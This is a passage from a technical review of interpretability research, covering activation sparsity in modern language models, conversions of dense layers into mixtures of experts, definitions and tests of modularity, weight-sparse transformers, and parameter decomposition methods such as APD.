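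### Neurons that are never quite off

Most current language models don't use ReLU, so the exact argument about inactive neurons does not apply to them. Many use SwiGLU, which computes

F(x) = (Swish(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each neuron now has two columns and one row. The first column determines its gate, and the second determines the value that the gate multiplies. Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) resembles ReLU for large positive z, but gives about −0.27 at z = −1 and −0.03 at z = −5. A neuron with a gate input of −1 and a value of 3 therefore contributes about −0.8 times its output row, where a ReLU gate would have contributed nothing.

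Whether such a model uses its neurons sparsely depends on how many small activations can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured this without retraining. For each token, they kept the largest activations that together made up a share p of the total size and set the rest to zero. For example, if the sizes are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, p = 0.8 keeps the first two and removes 60% of the activations. They looked for the largest fraction of activations they could remove while the model kept at least 99% of its average accuracy on nine tasks.

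They did this in two ways, ranking neurons either by the product of gate and value or by the gate alone. The table shows the percentage of neurons they could set to zero:

| Model | Ranked by product | Ranked by gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 23% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 74% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 44% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 47% | 17% |
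| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 66% | 40% |

These models therefore need between about a quarter and just over half of their neurons for each token, if we choose the neurons by the product. This use is sparse, but much less so than in T5, where only 2–3% of neurons were active. The two figures measure different things. T5's other neurons were exactly zero, so removing them changes nothing, while removing neurons here slightly changes the output on every token and nearly preserves only the average accuracy. Deja Vu showed a similar contrast between OPT and BLOOM, whose activation functions differ.

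Larger models usually tolerated more removal, but the two largest Qwen models were an exception. The limit also varied considerably between tasks, so the average in the table may be too high for some uses and too low for others. The researchers applied the same p to every layer, and a rule adapted to each layer might remove more. They found inactive neurons even within the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model built as a mixture of experts that runs only 8 of its 128 experts per token in each layer.

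Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, tested whether sparse mixtures of experts can approximate dense feed-forward layers. They approximated the layers well on activations from trained language models but not on random Gaussian inputs. Sparse use in these layers thus depends on the inputs they normally receive as well as on the weights. This doesn't contradict the sparsity that Li and colleagues found with random images, because they trained their networks on those images from the start.

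### Converting gated models to experts

Dropping individual neurons shows how many a model needs, but a mixture of experts has to drop them in groups. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, tested both approaches on the same models. They first kept only the half of the neurons with the largest gates for each token, without retraining. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 72.8% to 68.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 75.2% to 72.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

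They then built experts from these neurons. Using examples from dozens of language tasks, they calculated how much each neuron's average gate activation varies between tasks, relative to its mean. This helped them decide how many neurons in each layer should always run. They chose the most active neurons for this and used k-means clustering to divide the rest into experts according to their activity on the examples. The router scores each expert for an input using the average of its neurons' gate columns, so it needs no training either.

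Skipping 25% of the neurons in this form did more damage than skipping 50% of them individually:

| Model | Original accuracy | 50% of neurons skipped individually | 25% skipped as experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.8% | 68.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2% | 72.9% | 67.0% |

There are two possible reasons. The neurons that matter for a token may not fall into neat groups, so every skipped expert contains some useful ones. Or the groups may be good but the router may choose badly, since it only estimates the gates, while individual selection calculates every gate exactly. In T5, the router caused more of the loss than the grouping did. An experiment with a ground-truth router could distinguish the two explanations here as well.

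Zhao and colleagues also compared their experts with methods that permanently remove 25% of a model's structure. The better of two such methods reached 48.2% on Llama 3 and 65.0% on Qwen2.5. Choosing neurons for each input was much better in one model but only two points better in the other. The permanent methods also choose what to remove differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing neurons for each input.

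Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, use a similar method. Neurons whose activations are most often among the ten largest for a token form experts that always run. The method groups the rest by when they are active and uses one typical neuron from each group as its router. In their standard setting, three of eight experts always run and the router chooses three of the other five, so 37.5% of the neurons run on every input and 25% are skipped.

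They measured perplexity (lower is better) on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, for Llama 2 7B divided into 16 experts:

| Neurons skipped | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 5.27 | 5.25 | 5.78 | 6.55 | 7.71 | 9.56 | 12.73 |

The loss grows steadily as more neurons are skipped, with no sudden jump. These figures probably make the conversion look better than it is, because Pei and colleagues normally fine-tune the converted model on 2,048 samples of WikiText-2 itself. In a version with eight experts and 25% of the neurons skipped, fine-tuning lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 by 19%, from 7.32 to 5.92. On C4, a collection of web text, perplexity fell by only 6%, from 11.98 to 11.21. Much of the gain on WikiText-2 therefore came from adapting to Wikipedia text. This adaptation could also explain why the model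 that skips 12.5% of its neurons seems slightly better than the original.

Grouping made a clearer difference in this model than in T5. After the same fine-tuning, with 25% of the neurons skipped, MoEfication scored 35.17% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Replacing its router with the one from Pei and colleagues raised this to 37.33%, and also using their groups raised it to 44.02%. However, their groups include experts that always run, so part of the last gain may come from keeping the busiest neurons on rather than from grouping the others better.

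### What a retrained model says about the original

The strongest evidence about a trained network comes from conversions that do not change its weights. These include MoEfication in T5 before any adjustment, the thresholds in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and the versions of the two recent conversion methods without fine-tuning. The T5 models had been fine-tuned for their tasks, but not to make them sparser. If such a network still works after losing most of its neurons on each input, it did not need the removed neurons, even as a group, for that input.

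Changing the activation function weakens this link. To convert BERT-Large, which uses GELU, Zhang and colleagues first replaced GELU with ReLU and continued training for 400 steps, compared with about 10,000 in the original training. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.1% on SST-2 and from 85.2% to 84.8% on MNLI. More than 80% of inputs then activated under 10% of the neurons, and 30–40% of the neurons were enough for 97% of the performance. The network is unlikely to have learned an entirely new way to do these tasks in so little training. The result shows that a little training can turn the original into a sparse network with nearly the same abilities, but the original might still have relied on small negative activations that ReLU removes.

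D2DMoE's extra training is also short, but its loss directly rewards using fewer neurons, so the result is weaker evidence about the original network. As with attention heads that adapt during pruning, it is better evidence of how many neurons the task requires than of how many the original network used.

With enough training after conversion, the connection between the converted model and the original almost disappears. Zhao and colleagues trained their converted Qwen2.5-7B for another 200 billion tokens, using 16 of 64 experts for each token. Its average accuracy on eight tasks was 63.5%, compared with 72.5% for the original. After the same amount of training, a converted OLMo-7B scored 45.0% on MMLU, up from the original's 30.7%, but its score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fell from 77.1% to 61.2%. Changes this large mean the model learned and forgot a great deal, so its sparsity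 is weak evidence of what the original model did.

For lightly retrained models, one could test directly whether the retraining created the sparsity. One would record which neurons the retrained model uses for each input, then run the original model on the same input with only those neurons. If the original model's output stayed nearly the same, those neurons would already have been sufficient before retraining. Otherwise, the retraining would have created the sparsity.

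## Does sparse use make a network modular?

The experiments on attention heads and neurons give some support to the first two premises, that each input needs only part of a network and that this part varies between inputs. Premise 3, that the recurring parts are separable units, is a stronger claim. Testing it requires a definition of modularity, and researchers use at least three.

### Three meanings of modularity

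Some researchers look for densely connected groups of neurons, which have large weights within the group and small or zero weights to other groups. They can measure this from the weights alone, without running the network.

Other researchers look for specialisation, where a group of neurons responds mainly to one kind of input or task. To measure it, they run the network on many inputs and record its activations, without changing the network.

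Separability means that removing a group harms one job and leaves the others intact. Premise 3 depends on this property, which only ablation can test.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. Two groups of neurons with no weights between them might both be active on every input, so neither would be specialised. A neuron that responds only to French text is specialised, but removing it would do no harm if later layers didn't use its output.

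### Three imagined networks

Take three networks with 1,000 neurons each:

- Network A has 20 fixed groups of 50 neurons. Each input uses exactly one group, and all groups are used equally often.
- In network B, each input uses its own random set of 50 neurons.
- Network C also has 20 fixed groups of 50, but all of them work on every input. Each group computes one of the 20 numbers in the output.

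A and B both use 5% of their neurons on each input, and two inputs share 2.5 neurons on average in either network. In A, two inputs use the same group of 50 neurons one time in 20, and 50/20 = 2.5. In B, each of the first input's 50 neurons has a 5% chance of being in the second input's set, and 50 × 0.05 = 2.5.

A and B differ in which neurons are active together. In A, a neuron is always active with the other 49 in its group and never with any outside it. In B, if one neuron is active, every other neuron has the same 4.9% chance of being active too. Across all inputs, A uses only 20 sets of neurons, while about 10⁸⁵ sets are possible in B.

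| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons used per input | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Average number shared by two inputs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a second neuron is active when the first one is | 100% within a group, 0% between groups | 4.9% for any pair | 100% for any pair |
| Effect of removing 50 neurons | one group: 5% of inputs fail, the rest are unaffected | any 50: about 93% of inputs lose at least one neuron | one group: every input loses one of its 20 output numbers |

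B therefore has sparse use but no modules, while C is modular even though its use isn't sparse. C is a problem for the assumption, made by Bushnaq and colleagues in their report on language models, that a network can't be divided into separable units if it uses all its mechanisms on every input. C could still be called sparse for each output number separately, since only one group affects each number. But then the evidence for sparse use would have to be collected per output number, which the experiments on heads and neurons did not do.

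A real network is unlikely to be as tidy as A. More plausibly, it might have 100 groups of ten neurons, with each input using five of the groups. Each input again uses 5% of the neurons, and the average overlap is again 2.5 neurons, so we can't tell this network from B by these two figures either.

MoEfication's results suggest that T5 lies somewhere between A and B, because grouping neurons that are active together helped a trained router but made little difference with an exact one. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring combinations more directly in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They decomposed the contributions of hidden neurons in image classifiers into sparse "motifs", which they could use to change the networks' outputs. This is evidence that the classifiers are not as random as B, although a method that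 looks for sparse motifs is likely to find some anyway.

### Densely connected groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured how well the weights of trained networks divide into groups. They treated each network as a set of neurons joined by lines, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of its line. For a group X, W(X) is the total strength of the lines that leave the group. The volume, vol(X), adds up the strengths of all the lines at each neuron in the group. The score for a division into k groups is then

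n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ),

and a low score means clear groups.

For example, suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 4, and those from a to d and from b to c are 1. The weights at each neuron add up to 5, so any pair of neurons has a volume of 10. Splitting the network into {a, c} and {b, d} cuts connections with a total weight of 2, which gives an n-cut of 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Splitting it into {a, d} and {b, c} cuts a total weight of 8, which gives an n-cut of 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6.

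Filan and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for the 12 groups with the lowest n-cut. In a large network with even weights, 12 equal groups chosen at random would score about 11, because 11/12 of each group's connections would lead outside it. The study's untrained fully connected networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

A network with uneven weights can be somewhat clusterable even if those weights are arranged at random. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the trained network with the shuffled copies. Training usually lowered the n-cut, but trained networks were not always more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Small fully connected networks usually were if they had been trained with dropout. A mid-sized image classifier usually was not, unless it had been trained with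 both dropout and pruning of small weights. Six large ImageNet classifiers were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

They also tested whether independent jobs produce groups. In one dataset, each image showed two different digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In another, the two digits were the same, and the network only had to name the digit. The adding task lets a network process each half of the image separately before combining the results. Relative to their shuffled copies, the networks trained to add were more clusterable than those trained to name the digit, but their n-cuts were not lower in absolute terms.

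Scoring better than a shuffled copy is a low standard for modularity. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same measure, found networks that scored better than all 320 of their shuffled copies but still described them as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The measure also doesn't account for what the groups do. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out that two jobs can use the same neurons but different weights, in which case the neurons do little more than carry signals. They therefore looked for modules among the weights and defined each module by what it does.

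### Finding the weights for one operation

Csordás and colleagues trained a network, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Training the mask rewards correct answers on one chosen task and penalises every weight kept, so the mask should keep only the weights needed for that task. They then inverted the mask to remove those weights and keep all the others. If the task has its own module, the network with the inverted mask should fail at that task but still do the others.

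One experiment asked whether a network uses the same module when it has to do the same operation twice. The network received four two-digit numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. The feedforward network handled one pair at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both. The table shows its accuracy:

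| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those needed for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |

Guessing would give 1% accuracy. The network had learned addition twice, in two largely separate sets of weights. A recurrent network, which processes its input in steps, separated the two sums even more cleanly. Removing the weights for one sum left it with 2% accuracy on that sum and 99–100% on the other.

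This is good evidence of separability, but it goes against the idea that a network has one reusable part per job. Someone who had worked out how the network computes a + b would have to start again for c + d. In another experiment, where addition and multiplication shared inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where data enters and leaves the network than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that a shared module would need data from different places to be converted into the same form, and that this conversion is hard to learn.

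Their tests on language commands show a related problem. The commands follow simple rules, so that "jump twice" becomes "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a subset with enough examples to work out every rule. The masked networks did much worse on combinations outside the subset, so the masks had removed weights used only for those combinations. Some parts of these networks therefore served particular combinations rather than general rules.

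In image classifiers, masks trained on nine of the ten classes sharply reduced accuracy on the missing class and only slightly reduced it on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network labelled more aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

A mask finds a small set of weights that is enough for a task, but the intact network may rely on a different set. The inverted masks partly answer this objection by showing that removing the set does damage. Choosing which weights to keep is also a kind of training, so a mask might create an ability that the network did not have.

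Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, controlled for this by repeating their tests on networks with random weights. They studied tasks that combine two simpler rules, or subroutines. In one task, the network has to pick the odd one out of four images. The other three each show one shape inside another and touching it. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or it could learn a single template for the combination.

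Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for each subroutine and tested it on two sets of examples. In one set, the odd image breaks the "inside" rule, and in the other it breaks the "touching" rule. If the subroutines are separate, the weights for "inside" should perform better on the first set than on the second when they run alone, and removing them should hurt performance more on the first set.

The results mostly followed this pattern, in image classifiers and in a small BERT model that had to find ungrammatical sentences. But in networks that had to check both the number of shapes and whether they touch, detecting touching relied on a small, separate set of weights, while counting was spread more widely. Three of the results, including the one for counting, did not differ significantly from those for random networks. Starting from pretrained weights made the division more reliable in language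 models but not in image classifiers.

These experiments are the best evidence for premise 3 in ordinary networks, because they test separability directly. They don't support premise 4, because the researchers have to name a subroutine before they can train a mask for it, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. The networks and tasks are also small, and most of the tasks divide obviously into two halves.

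### Specialised groups of neurons

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for specialised groups in two larger language models. They used T5, divided into experts by MoEfication, and Switch Transformer, which is built as a mixture of experts. They tested how well each neuron's activation predicts the answer to each of 576 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 529 were about which sense of a word a sentence uses, 39 about whether a stated fact is true, and eight about language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

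For each question, they took the 1% of neurons in a layer that predict the answer best. An expert counts as functional if it contains more of these neurons, over all questions of one type, than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The table compares the percentage of functional experts with the percentage in random groups of the same size:

| Type of question | T5, random groups | T5, MoEfication groups | Switch, random groups | Switch, its own experts |
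| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word senses | 25.2% | 33.8% | 22.6% | 35.4% |
| Facts | 6.1% | 21.4% | 5.2% | 26.0% |
| Tasks | 0.7% | 12.0% | 0.3% | 21.9% |

The neurons for facts and tasks are clearly concentrated in certain experts, but for word senses, most of the effect also appears in random groups of neurons. This can happen because the same neurons are among the best for many questions, so whichever group contains them easily passes the test.

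Zhang and colleagues tested whether these experts matter by adding noise to 10% of the experts in T5's last four layers, or about 3% of all experts. They chose the experts whose neurons best predicted the answers on four datasets. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. When they added noise to more than 6% of a layer, disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons, which suggests that the neurons in an expert work together.

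The same noise also harmed five datasets that were not used to choose the experts. Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign that the experts' role is general. The result fits poorly with separability, because removing the module for one job should spare the others. But all nine datasets involve judging short texts, so they may depend on the same job. Testing whether the model could still recall facts or distinguish word senses would be more informative.

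The evidence from Switch Transformer is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues restricted its last four layers to either functional or non-functional experts and then fine-tuned it. The average score over seven tasks was 74.45 with only the functional experts and 72.78 without them, compared with 73.23 for the original. Removing the functional experts lowered the average by less than half a point, so other experts could do nearly the same work after some training.

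More recent studies of mixtures of experts also cast doubt on whether each expert has one recognisable job. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) examined 100 toy models with ten experts each, and 461 of the 1,000 experts did not represent a single feature cleanly. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that an expert in a real model usually serves a collection of largely unrelated "micro-domains", which are narrow topics or patterns. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that researchers should not expect routing to follow human categories unless training explicitly aims for it.

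### Networks trained to have parts

A mixture of experts uses its parameters sparsely by design, so it offers a test of whether sparse use produces modules. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard model with 128 experts per layer, eight of which run for each token. They kept only the 32 experts per layer most useful for a subject such as mathematics or history, and tested the model on that subject. Accuracy fell by an average of about 10 percentage points with 32 experts per layer, and about 15 with 16.

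The standard model had experts that specialised in features such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, rather than in subjects. Prepositions appear in texts on every subject, so a text on any subject uses most of the experts. Although each token uses few parameters, the model has no part for mathematics that can work alone.

Wang and colleagues then changed the training so that such parts would form. In their model, EMO, all the tokens in a document must use experts from a shared pool. The router selects the pool by averaging its scores for each expert over the document, without any subject labels. The pool's size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with subsets of any size.

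After this training, keeping 32 experts cost about 1 percentage point and keeping 16 cost about 3. The experts now followed subjects such as health, news and US politics. The complete model paid a small price for this:

| Test | Standard mixture | EMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
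| School mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

If a model performs well on a subject when only a subset of its experts is kept, that subset is enough for the subject. Removing the subset could still harm performance on other subjects, because their subsets may overlap with it. Wang and colleagues found that EMO used much less similar sets of experts for different subjects than the standard model did, so the subsets probably overlap less in EMO.

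Another approach, described in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), is to train an expert for each domain independently and then combine the experts in one model, so that developers can replace one expert without retraining the rest.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights themselves sparse by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string.

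For each task, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that performs well when all units outside it are held at their average activations. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predict code equally well. Holding only the circuit's units at their average activations severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. For the circuits to be fully separable, removing the one for quotation marks would also have to leave other tasks intact.

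The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects that a token opens a string, and another records whether the mark is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the position where the string has to close. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, which it did.

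A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability. This overhead is far higher than EMO's. Gao and colleagues have not scaled these models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In the more complex circuits, some concepts are still spread over several units that also do other work.

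These circuits may exist only because of the constraint, but there is some evidence that ordinary models contain similar ones. The trick with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. However, they had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, and they call these results preliminary.

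Other comparisons found larger differences. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models it tested. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a dense GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The new circuits overlapped with the originals by only about 40–50%, and the paper concludes that the training had reorganised the computation. Even a sparse model made from a dense one can therefore misrepresent the original's parts.

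### The case that networks are too entangled

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that looking for such parts is worthwhile. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, they compare neural networks to the weather and the brain, where many weak connections together produce behaviour that no single component explains. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns of activity, just as meteorologists study the weather without following individual molecules. They also regard it as only an assumption that a model reasons by processes people could understand.

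They also note that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can use only a very short explanation. They suggest that if such an explanation existed, the model could probably have been much smaller. A summary that keeps only the main patterns would lose the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This argument is strong against summarising a whole network but weaker against dividing one. A full description of network A would be as long as the network, but explaining any one output would involve only 50 neurons, and the same explanation would apply to every other input that uses that group. In network B, each input would need a new explanation. We can't tell from a model's size which of the two networks it resembles. The point about rare cases still applies, since an average can obscure them.

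Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and infer that individual components reveal less than how they are organised. But layers are only one kind of component. A network could lose a layer without much harm and still divide into parts in some other way if each layer slightly refines a shared estimate, or if the parts that do distinct jobs extend over several layers.

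Hendrycks and Hiscott's most relevant evidence is the field's past results. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, uses for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance, so other parts must have been involved. We would expect this if the set of parts in use shifts gradually between inputs instead of recurring as a unit. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to sparse autoencoders, a method for finding meaningful directions in activations, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

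The essay appeared in May 2025, six months before the results on weight-sparse transformers. Those results show that readable circuits are possible, but with drawbacks that support the essay's doubts about large models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The failures in ordinary networks are less conclusive, because they mostly concern neurons, small sets of components, or directions in the activations, and a network's parts need not correspond to any of these.

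## Dividing a single parameter vector

Finding parts without naming their jobs first, as premise 4 requires, means starting from the parameter vector θ. An obvious requirement is that the parts add up to θ, but this rules out almost nothing. For any vector P of the same length,

θ = P + (θ − P).

If the parts only have to add up to the network's parameter vector, one part could consist of random numbers, or of the weights of an unrelated network with the same shape. With 100 parts, one can choose 99 freely and set the last to whatever makes the sum correct. A useful division needs further conditions, and these largely determine what counts as a part.

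### Ready-made divisions

Neurons, heads and layers together make up the whole network, but each one often does several jobs. Superposition is one cause, but neurons can mix features without it.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). These directions are at right angles, so the features are not superposed, and a later layer can read either one without interference from the other. Yet both neurons respond to both features, so dividing the layer into individual neurons would split each feature between them.

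A standard way to split a matrix without relying on neurons is singular value decomposition. It writes the matrix W as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each term reads one direction v, writes one direction u and has a size σ, called a singular value. The reading directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions. Each term is a matrix of rank one. The number of terms equals the rank of W, which cannot be larger than its number of rows or columns. If a matrix handles more features than that, singular value decomposition cannot give each feature its own term.

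### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues illustrate this limit with a toy model of superposition that Elhage and others introduced in 2022. Its input x is a list of five features. Each is zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W with two rows and five columns compresses the input to two numbers, and the same matrix, turned on its side, expands them again:

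x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The network learns to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Column c of W is the direction that stores feature c. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so the five columns have to overlap. When the inputs are sparse enough, the columns often form a regular pentagon.

Suppose, for example, every column has length 1 and every bias is −0.31. Neighbouring columns are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while other pairs of columns have a dot product of −0.81. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). All entries but the first are interference. Adding the bias and applying ReLU removes the interference and leaves (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), which identifies the right feature but gives it too small a value. Longer columns would correct the size.

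The natural parts of this network are five matrices, Z₁ to Z₅. Z₁ contains the first column of W and zeros elsewhere, Z₂ contains the second column, and so on. They add up to W, and each has rank one, because it reads one feature and writes one direction.

When only feature 1 is present, we can replace W with Z₁. The result before the bias is then (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the final output is again (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Partial ablation doesn't change the output either. If we multiply Z₂ by a number m between 0 and 1, the second entry becomes 0.31m, and the bias still brings it to zero or below. The four unused parts therefore pass even the strictest ablation test.

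Singular value decomposition can return only two parts for this matrix. For a regular pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid answer. Whichever pair it returns, at least four of the five features need both parts.

The five columns overlap in the two-dimensional space of activations, but Z₁ to Z₅ do not overlap in the ten-dimensional space of parameters, because each has its non-zero weights in a different column. Features can therefore share activation dimensions and still have separate weights, which is a strong reason to look for a network's parts among its parameters.

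The separation fails on some inputs. When features 1 and 3 both equal 1, their columns point in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancel, leaving 0.19 for each feature before the bias is added. Feature 2, whose column lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 before the bias. The output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), which is nonzero only for feature 2, even though that feature is absent from the input. With only Z₁ and Z₃, the output would be zero everywhere, so reproducing this error also requires Z₂. Only about 1% of inputs contain exactly two features that are not neighbours.

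### Three criteria for a good division

Braun and colleagues propose that the parts of a network, which they call parameter components, should meet three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's parameters.
- Minimality: reproducing the network's output on any one input takes as few components as possible.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little machinery as possible, which means few layers and matrices of low rank.

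The five columns of the toy model do well on all of the criteria. Leaving out any one of them would allow a clearly wrong division.

Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. That component would equal the full parameter vector, and every input would need only one component, so no other division could do better on minimality. But this division would not explain how the network works.

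Without minimality, every weight could be its own component. The toy model would then have ten extremely simple components that add up to W, and each feature would need two of them. A single input to a language model could need millions of components. The two parts from singular value decomposition would also be acceptable without minimality.

Without faithfulness, the components could describe a different network that behaves the same way. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the identity matrix I, which leaves the input unchanged, and the inputs always point in one of the five directions of the pentagon. Five rank-one matrices could each pass on one direction, so each input would need only one of them, even though the layer applies the same operation to every input. But these matrices add up to 2.5·I instead of I. Shrinking them to 40% of their size corrects the sum, but then each one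 alone passes on only 40% of its input.

This case matters because methods that decompose activations have a similar problem, called feature splitting. When researchers allow such a method more features, it produces finer ones, even if the layer does the same thing to every input. According to Braun and colleagues, faithfulness prevents this, because with extra components the sum would no longer equal the original parameters. In the example, however, a leftover component of −1.5·I would correct the sum, so faithfulness prevents splitting only when combined with the requirement that unused components can be ablated in any combination.

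Their own method did not pass this test. In their 2025 paper on a successor, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the toy model and reported that the original method failed to find the right components, but the successor found them.

### Minimum description length

The three criteria come from the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest description. Here, the description must record which components affected the output on a given input, and by how much.

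Suppose there are C components and recording each one's contribution takes α bits, or C·α bits in total. If only a few components contributed, listing only those is shorter. Each entry then takes α bits for the contribution and log₂C bits to identify the component. Minimality shortens this list by reducing the number of active components. With 1,024 components, ten of them active, and α = 16, the full record takes 16,384 bits and the short list takes 10·(16 + 10) = 260 bits.

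Simpler components take fewer bits, because a component of rank r counts as r contributions with a shared label and takes r·α + log₂C bits. Two rank-one pieces that are active together take 52 bits as separate components and 42 bits as one. When only one of them is active, it takes 26 bits as a separate component, but the merged component still takes 42. If the two pieces are active equally often, merging them saves bits on average when each is active on more than 76% of the inputs that use the other.

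That threshold depends on α. With α = 64, it rises to 93%. Braun and colleagues note that everything merges into one component if α is zero, and that every component has rank one if α is infinitely large. They describe α as the resolution of the decomposition. So even if we accept the principle, it gives a range of divisions rather than a single one.

The principle also cannot find some kinds of module. In network C from the previous section, 20 separate groups of neurons are all active on every input, so the shortest description merges them into one component, even though removing any one group would damage only one output number.

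The penalty for rank is also open to question. Braun and colleagues did this work at Apollo Research, and in the comments on Apollo's announcement of the method, a reader asked why a component of higher rank should need more than one number. One number is enough to specify whether a component is switched on, whatever its rank. One of the method's authors replied that the calculation works if someone wants to know separately what each rank-one piece contributes, but conceded that it was unclear why anyone would, and called this part of the argument unsatisfying.

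If the reader is right, the shortest description treats the whole network as one component, so description length alone no longer justifies preferring simple components. One can still prefer them for other reasons, such as being easier to understand, and the reader thought it would be natural to add this preference separately. But the criteria would then reflect what people want from an explanation as well as how the network is built.

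### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun and colleagues turned the criteria into a training procedure, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). The network under study stays fixed. APD trains a set of components, each of which is a vector as long as the network's entire parameter vector. Every training step uses a batch of inputs:

1. Run the original network on each input and calculate the gradient of each output with respect to the parameters. The dot product of this gradient with a component estimates how much the output would change without that component. The component's attribution is the square root of the average squared estimate over all outputs. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.4 for two outputs, for example, give an attribution of about 0.35.
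2. Keep the components with the highest attributions across the whole batch, with an average of k per input. One input can therefore keep several components while another keeps none.
3. For each input, add up the components it keeps, run the network with the resulting weights and compare the output with the original.
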